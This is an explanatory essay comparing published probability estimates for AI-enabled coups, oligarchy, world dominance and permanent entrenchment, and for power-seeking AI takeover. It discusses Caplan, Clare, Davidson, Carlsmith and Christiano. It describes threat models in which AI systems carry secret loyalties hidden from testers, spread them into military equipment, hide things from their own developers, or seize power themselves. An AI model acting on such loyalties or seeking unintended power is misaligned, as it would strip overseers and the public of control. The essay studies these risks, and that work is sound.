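# Why it is hard to put probabilities on AI-enabled coups, oligarchy and permanent rule

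## What outcomes are people trying to put a number on?

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will let a small group of people make most of the important decisions in a country, or in the world, with no effective check on them. Rulers and companies have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders, stall or strike. AI systems able to do all their work would remove that dependence, and with it much of the leverage that ordinary people hold. Some researchers consider this danger comparable to the better-known danger of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they were meant to serve. A few have estimated the probability of AI-enabled power concentration.

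Those probabilities cover several different events. Someone who gives a probability of "human takeover" might mean a coup in a single country, a gradual shift to rule by the owners of AI companies, control over the whole world, or a regime that nobody can ever remove.

### What kind of number this is

A frequency is a count divided by a number of opportunities. For example, if three coups happen in a hundred countries over ten years, that is three in a thousand country-years, or 0.3 per cent per country-year. Anyone with the same records and the same definition of a coup will get the same answer.

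A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It doesn't require repeated trials, so people can give one for an event that can happen only once. The researcher Rose Hadshar cites an example in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile first published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2025 and updated that December. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members post predictions, gave a 30 per cent chance that some G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. That figure expresses how strongly those forecasters believed the claim, given what they knew. Two well-informed people can give different figures without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

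A single outcome can therefore hardly refute such a number. If the weapon appears, that doesn't show that a forecaster who said 30 per cent was wrong. The usual test is calibration, meaning that about 30 per cent of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance should happen. That test requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and nobody has that many about AI-enabled coups.

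Forecasters still use past frequencies as starting points. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. At 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one coup in a given country over a decade is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. This assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which people who worry about AI deny. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, so a forecaster who counts only mature democracies starts near zero, while one who counts every country starts higher.

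A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for judging later whether the answer was yes or no. "When will there be general AI?" has no answer that everyone would accept, so Metaculus ties its version of the question to a set of cognitive and robotics tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives this example, and one of the tests is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human. Wording can move a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers were asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be fully automated, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

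### Four outcomes

*Seizure of one state.* An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by a small group that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. The group may come from outside the government, or its leader may already hold the top office and remove the limits on its power, which is called an executive coup or self-coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine this outcome at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

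Forethought's April 2025 report names three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems might obey one leader and replace human staff, whose loyalty the leader must earn and keep. The second is secret loyalty, where AI systems appear to serve their institution but actually serve a hidden person or group. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. All three require AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments and armies use such systems. Forethought also holds that the three factors reinforce one another, so the total risk is higher than if they were independent.

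Because the argument starts from very capable AI, a probability for this outcome has at least two parts: the chance that such AI arrives by some date, and the chance of a coup if it does. Someone who puts the first at 50 per cent and the second at 20 per cent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a coup by that route. If the 20 per cent were quoted without its condition, readers would think the person's estimate was twice as high as it is.

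*Oligarchy without a seizure.* Oligarchy is rule by a few, here through wealth and control of AI, and it can come about without anyone breaking the law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketched a version set in a country like the United States. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and many are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. No single event in this scenario is a coup. Hadshar also described a range of endings, from a handful of people in control to a fairly broad set of organisations holding the real power while elections decide little.

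*Dominance over the world.* *AI-enabled coups*, the post with which Davidson introduced the Forethought report, treats world domination as a further step that might follow a coup in whichever country leads in AI. A country or company might also dominate without a coup, by outgrowing everyone else until it was richer than the rest of the world combined. None is close to that now. By the figures in the 80,000 Hours profile, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 per cent. The profile lists demanding conditions for outgrowing the world, including a starting share above half of world output and enough internal discipline to keep the technology from spreading. Dominance by a country would not necessarily mean rule by a small group, since the country could remain a democracy at home while billions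 of foreigners had no say.

*Entrenchment.* This outcome concerns how long a regime holds power, whereas the other three concern who holds it. A regime entrenches itself when it makes its own removal very unlikely for a very long time; writers call this "lock-in" when they treat the result as permanent. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why AI might help: people whose labour nobody needs cannot gain much by striking, a government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse list value lock-in separately from power concentration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although some of the same technologies lead to both. The separation makes sense because a regime could hold 1 per cent of the world's resources for ever without dominating anyone outside its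 borders, and a world dictator could fall within a year.

### Extreme power concentration and the routes to it

Hadshar writes about extreme power concentration, which 80,000 Hours defines as a situation in which a small number of people can make all of the important decisions about the future. This is a broader category than a coup, but also a more demanding one. It excludes cases in which AI systems hold the power, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many scenarios would mix human and AI power.

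Three routes lead there, alone or together:

- Power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize control of existing institutions.
- Economic forces, which could make some actors rich enough to steer governments or ignore them. At present a government has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive, because they pay the taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would go.
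- Epistemic interference, the loss of people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together on it. Powerful people may cause this deliberately, or events may just move too fast.

The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, and Hadshar worries chiefly about combinations. Controlling a government makes it easier to gather wealth, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is less likely to resist either. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate the three routes separately and add up the results, because success on one changes the odds on the others. Several things could also prevent a takeover. AI may stop improving before it becomes powerful enough, companies may fail to gain a lasting lead over one another, and voters, courts and the press may react in time. People seeking power may also hesitate to trust an AI that could turn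 on them.

A successful power grab over one institution is not the same as extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government in the world, makes all the important decisions. A coup could be one of many steps toward extreme concentration or, if a few people already held most of the power, the last step. Someone can therefore consistently think that a coup in a leading country is fairly likely and that extreme concentration is much less likely.

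People who work on the subject have different outcomes in mind. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the revised profile, that there is no consensus yet on how to think about it. Some people fear rule by one person or a handful, while others also include unchecked power held by hundreds or thousands. Some focus on a deliberate seizure of power, and others on economic pressures that nobody planned. Some also see no meaningful distinction between human takeover and AI takeover, and count both as power concentration.

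### One invented history, several verdicts

Suppose a rich democracy, the world leader in AI, gets most of its tax revenue from two AI companies. Its elected president declares an emergency and postpones an election, and the highest court approves. The election never takes place. Parliament still meets, but about two thousand people (the president's circle, senior officials, and the companies' executives and largest shareholders) make all the important decisions. The country's economy grows to 45 per cent of world output. Other governments still run their own schools and courts, but they stop defying the country on trade, weapons or AI. After thirty years the ruling group quarrels and splits, and a fair election removes what is left of it.

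Two judges who agree on every one of these facts could still fill in a score sheet in opposite ways.

| Outcome | Strict judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of one state | No: nobody removed the incumbent, and a court approved | Yes: the president carried out an executive coup |
| Oligarchy | No: two thousand people are too many | Yes: two thousand people rule many millions |
| Dominance over the world | No: the rest of the world still produces more | Yes: no other government dares to refuse |
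| Entrenchment | No: the regime fell after thirty years | Yes: for most of that time its fall was very unlikely |

Both judges can cite published definitions. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, most scholars of coups follow Powell and Thyne (2011), who define a coup as an attempt by members of the existing elite to remove the incumbent leader completely. A president who overstays has removed nobody, so this definition supports the strict judge. The generous judge can cite Forethought, which counts executive coups. On entrenchment, she can cite *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats a stable world dictatorship as grave enough to count even if a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. A third judge who accepted two thousand people as "a few" but otherwise agreed with the strict judge would find exactly one outcome, oligarchy. None of the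 three would find extreme power concentration in Hadshar's sense, because other governments still decide a good deal for themselves.

In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter imagines AI systems that keep a human leader in place because he is useful to them, while he believes he is in charge. If the two thousand were in that position, some forecasters would reclassify the entire history as an AI takeover.

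Even when the outcomes are clearly defined, they can overlap, so their separate probabilities do not determine the chance that at least one of them happens. For example, a forecaster might give 4 per cent to a seizure of power, 10 per cent to oligarchy, 2 per cent to world dominance and 5 per cent to entrenchment (these figures are invented). The chance of at least one could be as low as 10 per cent, if the other three only ever occur together with oligarchy, or as high as 21 per cent, if no two ever occur together.

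## Which probabilities have been published, and what do they rest on?

At least three people have published a probability with enough reasoning for a reader to check it. Bryan Caplan, an economist, put the chance of a long-lasting totalitarian world government at 5 per cent in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and repeated the figure that year on the economics website Econlib. Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, *Stable totalitarianism*, put the chance of a similar outcome at about 0.3 per cent after a revision. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, gave 10 per cent in two interviews in the summer of 2025.

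### Three figures for three events

Caplan and Clare were estimating entrenchment, while Davidson was estimating a seizure of power in one state. The time limits differ as well.

| | Caplan | Clare | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A totalitarian government of the world | A totalitarian regime that entrenches itself | An AI-enabled coup |
| Place | The whole world | The world, or a large part of it | The United States |
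| Must begin within | 1,000 years | Roughly a century | 30 years |
| Must last | 1,000 years or more | Centuries or millennia, perhaps for ever | No minimum |
| Probability | 5% | 0.3% | 10% |

Clare's profile defines totalitarianism as autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of the whole population. This excludes a dictatorship that leaves most people alone, however long it lasts, and rule by a few rich owners of AI companies. Davidson's event, a coup, is broader in that respect because it counts whatever kind of government follows.

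Converting the figures to a common period doesn't help much, because Caplan probably didn't think of the risk as evenly spread. If it were, his 5 per cent over ten centuries would come to about 0.5 per cent per century, close to Clare's 0.3. But on Econlib he remarked that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime threat, and offered his own chapter as an example. A risk of 0.5 per cent per century is thousands of times larger than that. If he meant the comparison literally, nearly all of his 5 per cent must lie in later centuries.

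Davidson's time horizon comes from *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode of 17 July 2025. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Davidson guessed 10 per cent and added that he was thinking about the United States. In August he gave the same figure for the United States, with no time limit, in an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

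Those two answers are compatible if most of the danger falls within 30 years, and Davidson does expect it to pass. He told Docker that once AI systems run the economy, the government and the army, and are built to maintain a balance of power, a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted one. His 10 per cent therefore shouldn't be extended to a century at a constant rate, which would give about 30 per cent. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number. He said only that nobody could rule out AI research being automated in three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power a year after that.

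These qualifications tend to disappear when other people repeat the figures. In his introduction to the rebroadcast, the host of The Cognitive Revolution gives the 10 per cent and the 30 years but doesn't say that the estimate is for the United States, so a listener could easily take it as the chance of a coup anywhere. Davidson presumably puts that chance much higher, since he told Filan that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" and adds that others have gone as high as 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is presumably Caplan's, but the piece omits his thousand-year period.

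### Where the inputs come from

Caplan did not build his 5 per cent out of steps. He judged the whole outcome at once, admitted that this involved guesswork, and then said how his answer would change if certain things happened. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a later edition of Clare's profile, reproduces these conditional probabilities:

- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years;
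- 25 per cent if it falls to one;
- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate and people keep their reproductive freedom;
- 10 per cent if the same screening comes with extensive government regulation.

If a list of conditions covers every possibility without overlap, the overall probability is the average of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its condition. Suppose that the number of countries either does not fall or falls to one, and call the chance of the fall *p*. Then 0.05 = 0.25*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 0.2. Caplan's 5 per cent therefore roughly corresponds to a one-in-five chance of a single world state and a one-in-four chance that such a state would turn totalitarian and last. A full calculation would also need figures for the cases in between, such as two hundred countries merging into twenty,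 which the passage does not give.

The 0.1 per cent figure is low almost by definition, because a world government can hardly arise while the number of independent countries holds steady. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from unification. Someone who accepts Caplan's conditional figures but gives a single world state only a 2 per cent chance should put the total at about 0.6 per cent, and someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should put the total between 12 and 13 per cent. Caplan himself worried that exaggerated fear of global catastrophes would be used to justify a world government. He did not mention AI in any of the four conditions, so anyone who cites his 5 per cent as an estimate of AI risk is adding an assumption of their own.

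Clare, by contrast, multiplied three probabilities, which 80,000 Hours presents as a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation:

- *Feasibility*, 25 per cent: future technologies, AI in particular, make entrenchment technically possible.
- *Attempt*, 25 per cent: a leader or group tries to use them for that purpose.
- *Success*, 5 per cent: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule.

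The product, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05, is 0.003125, or about 0.3 per cent.

The profile contains a good deal of history. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy. Communist regimes governed about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. Totalitarian regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, resistance at home, or trouble after a leader's death, and AI might reduce all three threats, for example through surveillance that could find dissidents before they organise. All this makes it plausible that totalitarian regimes will keep arising and that one of them might last much longer than any has so far. But the 25 per cent for feasibility cannot be calculated from past regimes, because the technology in question does not exist yet.

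Clare does give reasons for the 5 per cent. A would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance, and head off many future social and technical changes. These reasons support a low number, but they don't favour 5 per cent over 1 or 15, and Clare acknowledges that the true value could be much higher or lower. He also says the figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If people saw the low figure and resisted less, it would become too low.

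Davidson gave his number before his reasons. On AXRP he called the 10 per cent "very made up" and said that his probability of AI takeover was about the same. When Filan asked him to explain it, Davidson began with conditions he considers fairly likely: a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, the government could take control of how they use it, the companies' chief executives face few effective checks, and those executives will want somewhat more power than they have. He considers the remaining steps less likely. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would also have to work, which would require the secret loyalty to spread into military equipment. He suggested two steps of 40 per cent each, which he took to be in the region of 10 per cent.

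Two steps of 40 per cent multiply to 16 per cent. To bring that down to 10, the fairly likely conditions would need a combined probability of about 63 per cent. That is plausible, but Davidson didn't give this figure. He was thinking aloud, and the steps are better evidence of what he considered than of how he reached the number. In his answer to Docker in July, he instead started from existing political trends in the United States, which he thought would carry a risk of around 2 per cent over 30 years without AI. He raised this to 10 per cent because he expects fast progress in AI while companies go unregulated and the president is poorly constrained. He didn't say whether the 10 per cent includes the original 2.

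### How far a product of guesses can move

Clare's calculation has changed a lot since he first published the profile in June 2024. Readers of an early version quoted different inputs from it: a 10 per cent chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that the inventor is or becomes a totalitarian state, and a 1 per cent chance that this state entrenches itself permanently. The product is 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 30,000, and some readers objected that this was far too low. 80,000 Hours' forum copy of *Stable totalitarianism*, dated 29 October 2024, has the newer inputs and a note that the organisation had updated the article in response to feedback.

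The result had grown about a hundredfold in a few months, because its three inputs rose by factors of 2.5, about 8 and 5. Part of the increase comes from redefining the steps. The early version required a totalitarian state to control the decisive AI system, whereas the later one requires only that some leader or group try to use the technology. In August 2024, between the first publication and the October copy, *Why Orwell would hate AI* gave the estimate "much less than 1%", which is consistent with both calculations.

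Changing the later inputs shows the same behaviour.

| Change to the later inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 |
| Success 50% instead of 5% | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 |
| Attempt 75% instead of 25% | 0.94%, or about 1 in 107 |
| All three doubled | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| All three halved | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,560 |

If three inputs are multiplied together and are all too high, or all too low, by a factor of two, the product is off by a factor of eight. Doubling all three therefore gives a result 64 times as large as halving all three. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3). But when one person guesses all three inputs, the same optimism or pessimism may well affect each guess and keep the errors from cancelling.

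Small inputs also leave more room for upward revision. The 5 per cent for success could rise twentyfold, and the two 25 per cents could each rise fourfold. Someone who took seriously the profile's own account of how AI could remove foreign rivals, domestic resistance and the succession problem might put success at 50 per cent, which alone would raise the total to about 3 per cent. The chance of an attempt may also be too low. According to 80,000 Hours, several Chinese emperors tried immortality elixirs, and Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. If a technology for permanent rule existed for decades in a world with dozens of autocracies, 25 per cent seems low for the chance that anyone would try it. The best defence of the figure is that only a few governments might ever have the technology.

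Davidson's two-step estimate is less fragile, because its probabilities start closer to the middle of the scale. Two steps at 30 per cent each make 9 per cent, and at 50 per cent, the most he was willing to give them, they make 25. The number of steps affects his result more. In the same interview, he and Filan discussed at least four obstacles to a coup by a company: an executive may balk at doing something so extreme, testers may discover the secret loyalty years later, the loyalty may fail to reach hundreds of specialised military systems, and the executive may fear that the AI's real loyalty lies elsewhere. If the chance of overcoming each obstacle were 40 per cent, the product would be 2.6 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for two steps at 40 per cent, even though only the number of steps listed had changed.

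### Steps that depend on one another

The 2.6 per cent figure is too low if completing one step makes the next more likely. For example, an AI company able to hide a secret loyalty from every outside tester is probably also good at designing military systems that carry it. Each later step needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and in such cases that probability is higher than the one a forecaster would give the step when considering it alone.

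Clare correctly states that his 5 per cent is the chance of success assuming that entrenchment is possible and that someone tries. That assumption is still hard to keep in mind, because attempts are not a random sample of situations. A leader who expects to fail has good reason not to start. Filan made a version of this point to Davidson on AXRP. He said that an executive who managed to build an AI that hides its loyalties from everyone else should worry that it is hiding something from him too, and that even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI might put him off. Davidson doubted that this would stop a company already willing to sell its systems everywhere, but he agreed that fear of misalignment would make companies hesitate.

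An invented example based on Clare's figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that entrenchment has become feasible, and that in half of the possible situations one state is far ahead of all the others in AI. In those situations, someone makes an attempt 40 per cent of the time, and an attempt would succeed 9 per cent of the time. In the other half, the leading states are evenly matched, someone makes an attempt 10 per cent of the time, and an attempt would succeed 1 per cent of the time. Averaged over all situations, the chance of an attempt is 25 per cent and the chance that an attempt would succeed is 5 per cent, as in the profile. But most attempts happen where one state is far ahead, so 7.4 per cent of actual attempts succeed, which raises the full product from 0.31 to 0.46 per cent. A forecaster who estimated the chance of success by picturing an average situation would be too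 low by a third.

Dependence can also lower the chance of success. The advances that make entrenchment feasible for one government may soon reach its rivals, making a decisive advantage harder to gain. New technology could also help resistance movements share information, according to 80,000 Hours. Davidson thinks that by the time secret loyalties become technically possible, people may have recognised the danger and put checks in place. If feasibility tends to arrive together with rivals and safeguards, the chance of success given feasibility is lower than it would be for a single dictator who faced neither. Clare's three numbers don't show which of these effects is stronger.

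### Routes outside the calculation

A chain of steps describes one way for something to happen. The profile lists four ways to reach stable totalitarianism:

- A totalitarian government gains such an advantage, perhaps through AI, that it dominates the world.
- International institutions grow powerful for good reasons, such as preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, and then drift or fall into totalitarian hands.
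- Someone in a democracy uses an advanced AI system to undermine its institutions and becomes a new dictator.
- A totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance and AI to hold its own population indefinitely.

The calculation uses one chain for all four, and its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. That requirement makes sense for world domination, but much less for a government that only wants to keep the country it already has. According to the profile, such a government wouldn't need to be first with the technology, because it could buy, copy or steal it. Yet 80,000 Hours suggests elsewhere on the page that a totalitarian actor entrenching itself in one of the most powerful countries may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If "rivals" means only other states, the calculation leaves out this route. If it also means domestic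 opponents, the calculation includes the route but applies the same 5 per cent to conquering the world and to staying in power at home, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Leaving out a route distorts a small estimate proportionally more than a large one. If the missing routes added one percentage point, Clare's total would more than quadruple, from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, while Davidson's would rise from 10 to 11 per cent.

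Davidson's estimate may leave out a whole route, a coup by a president. The two doubtful steps he described, an executive's decision to build in a secret loyalty and its spread into military equipment, belong to a coup by an AI company. Davidson told Filan that a president could instead argue openly that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, point to tension with China, and push the policy through against opposition. Davidson considers it unclear whether current law would forbid this. He also thinks it could work without superhuman strategic advice, because the strategy is obvious. The route's success would depend on whether Congress, the courts and the officers who buy military systems manage to stop it, and whether robots have replaced enough soldiers for a loyal army to be decisive.

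Davidson noticed the gap while he was answering. He said that the figure should perhaps be higher, since there is both a company route and an executive route, and that perhaps the two should simply be added, but he did not give a revised figure. A president and a chief executive can hardly both seize the same country, so their chances can be added exactly, provided that each figure already allows for the possibility that the other succeeds first. If the 10 per cent covered only the company route and the executive route were equally likely, the total would be 20 per cent. But if the 10 per cent already reflected a general sense of the danger from both, adding another 10 would count the executive route twice.

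## Are estimates of AI takeover really better grounded?

Davidson gave AI takeover the same 10 per cent probability as an AI-enabled coup in the United States. If estimates of takeover rest on better evidence, his takeover figure deserves more trust. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good place to check, because it gives a probability for every step of its argument and many other people have since estimated the same probabilities.

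### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he worries about, which he calls APS systems (for advanced, planning and strategically aware), outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would do for them.

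Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. *APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070*: 65 per cent. This comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy.
2. *There are strong incentives to build them*: 80 per cent. He expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks, though collections of narrow systems might do the work instead.
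3. *Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy*: 40 per cent. Developers don't directly control what goals a system learns, but training and testing might remove most of the dangerous tendencies.
4. *Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage*: 65 per cent. He expects less responsible developers to take the risk and others to feel pressure to follow.
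5. *The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power*: 40 per cent. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still a long way from losing control of the world.
6. *That loss is an existential catastrophe*: 95 per cent. Carlsmith admits he hasn't thought about this one very much.

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without new figures for the premises. Raising just the third premise from 40 to 60 per cent and the fifth from 40 to 55 would double the product.

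He acknowledged that the result is unstable. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises produces a lower total. Davidson's steps have the same problem. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he doubted that this proved much because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

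### Other people's numbers for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published twelve reviews between 2021 and 2023, most of which gave a probability for each premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for probabilities on the same premises. Carlsmith described their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the superforecasters and three of the reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance; and the philosopher David Thorstad.

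| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 5. Humans permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
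| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a difference of almost four million times. The median is a little under 3 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate isn't well grounded if "well grounded" means that informed people who look at the same argument reach similar numbers.

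Still, the premises show where people disagree. The superforecasters consider the first three premises, taken together, twice as likely as Carlsmith does (42 per cent against 21). Assuming those are true, they give the remaining three only a 0.5 per cent chance, where Carlsmith gives 25. So they are more worried than he is that people will build dangerous systems, but far more confident that people will contain them. A reader who saw only the overall estimates, 5 per cent for Carlsmith and 1 per cent for the superforecasters, might have guessed that the superforecasters simply expected AI to arrive later.

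Part of the gap is also about ethics. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he considers that largely a philosophical question. He lowered his confidence in his own view somewhat, but their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far their track record applies to questions about the distant future.

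The last two rows of the table are also a reason to be careful about multiplying probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. One of his worries was what forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy, which is estimating the probability of a step without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 per cent is about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. Aggregation may explain some of that gap, since the product of a group's medians doesn't generally equal the median of its members' products.

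Other researchers have reused the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto them, so readers can look up the evidence that bears on each premise. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, the MTAIR project built Carlsmith's argument into a software model of AI risk.

### Attempts to break down coup risk

Carlsmith's number doesn't cover AI-enabled coups. In a footnote he excludes scenarios in which "AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". Much of the writing on coups and power concentration describes the risk in words rather than numbers. Forethought writes of "a significant risk of AI-enabled coups", and 80,000 Hours considers the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning". Carlsmith gave "significant risk" as an example of a phrase he wanted to replace with numbers,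 so that people could disagree more productively.

Davidson has set out a three-step outline for each danger. Both begin with people developing superhuman AI. In the takeover version, the AI is misaligned and wants power, and it seizes power for itself. In the coup version, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for that group. The outlines are usable, but he attached no probabilities to them. The two steps he put at 40 per cent each on AXRP come closest to a numerical breakdown of coup risk, but he never fixed their wording, so other people would struggle to give their own estimates for them.

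The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* suggests a less dramatic pathway, in which plotters might pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls the most capable AI. It argues that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, makes the first three steps of that pathway more plausible. This could be a useful reason to raise an existing estimate, but it doesn't provide a starting one.

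Economists have gone further with ordinary coups. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses data from many countries to estimate a model that separates the effects of how much participants would gain from success, how strong the regime is, and how good the participants' information is. In a global game, each person decides whether to join without knowing exactly how strong the regime is or what everyone else has seen. It is doubtful that the model would carry over to AI-enabled coups, because a plotter whose soldiers are machines has far fewer people to coordinate, though the payoffs and the strength of the regime would still matter.

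Coups are harder to break down into premises partly because each happens in a particular country, by a particular route. Carlsmith's question concerns the whole world, so a single list of premises is enough. A list for coups in the United States would need at least one branch each for presidents and companies, because they face different obstacles, and most of its premises would have to change before anyone could use it for China.

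### Human power grabs in Christiano's list

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, published a broader set of guesses in 2023, which the forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He gave 46 per cent to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46 per cent is a sum of separate possibilities:

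- AI takeover, 22 per cent. Of this, 15 points are for systems that humans build and 7 for still smarter systems that those systems build.
- Additional extinction risk, 9 per cent. Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
- Messing up in some other way, 15 per cent. His examples are driving ourselves crazy, making unwise commitments and "creating a permanent dystopia".

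A dictator who used AI to take over the world permanently would presumably belong under permanent dystopia. Christiano gave no separate figure for such dictatorships, so they could account for nearly all of the last 15 per cent or hardly any of it. If a coup set off a war that killed most people, it would count instead as extinction risk, and if the dictator's AI later overthrew him, it would count as AI takeover. A dictatorship that collapsed after fifty years might not count at all, even if it was terrible, because the future would still be open.

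A commenter on the forum post made much the same point about a dictator whom AI keeps alive and in power. The commenter argued that whether such a regime ruins the future irreversibly depends largely on one person's psychology, and that a very long dictatorship could still give way to something good. The commenter also thought oligarchy stabilised by AI was much more likely than rule by one person, and oligarchy fits the list even less well.

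Similarly, in his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland gave 30 per cent to the scenario in the six premises and about 35 to 40 per cent to any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. The extra 5 to 10 points must include everything the premises leave out, along with whatever probability he gave to human power grabs that ruin the future.

Christiano warned readers to treat all his estimates as having half a significant figure, and said that on different days he might answer 33, 50 or 66 per cent to the same question. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build related to his day job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. He advised still less deference to his other estimates, which cover outcomes such as human dictatorship and for which he claimed no special knowledge.

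### What tests and incidents can measure

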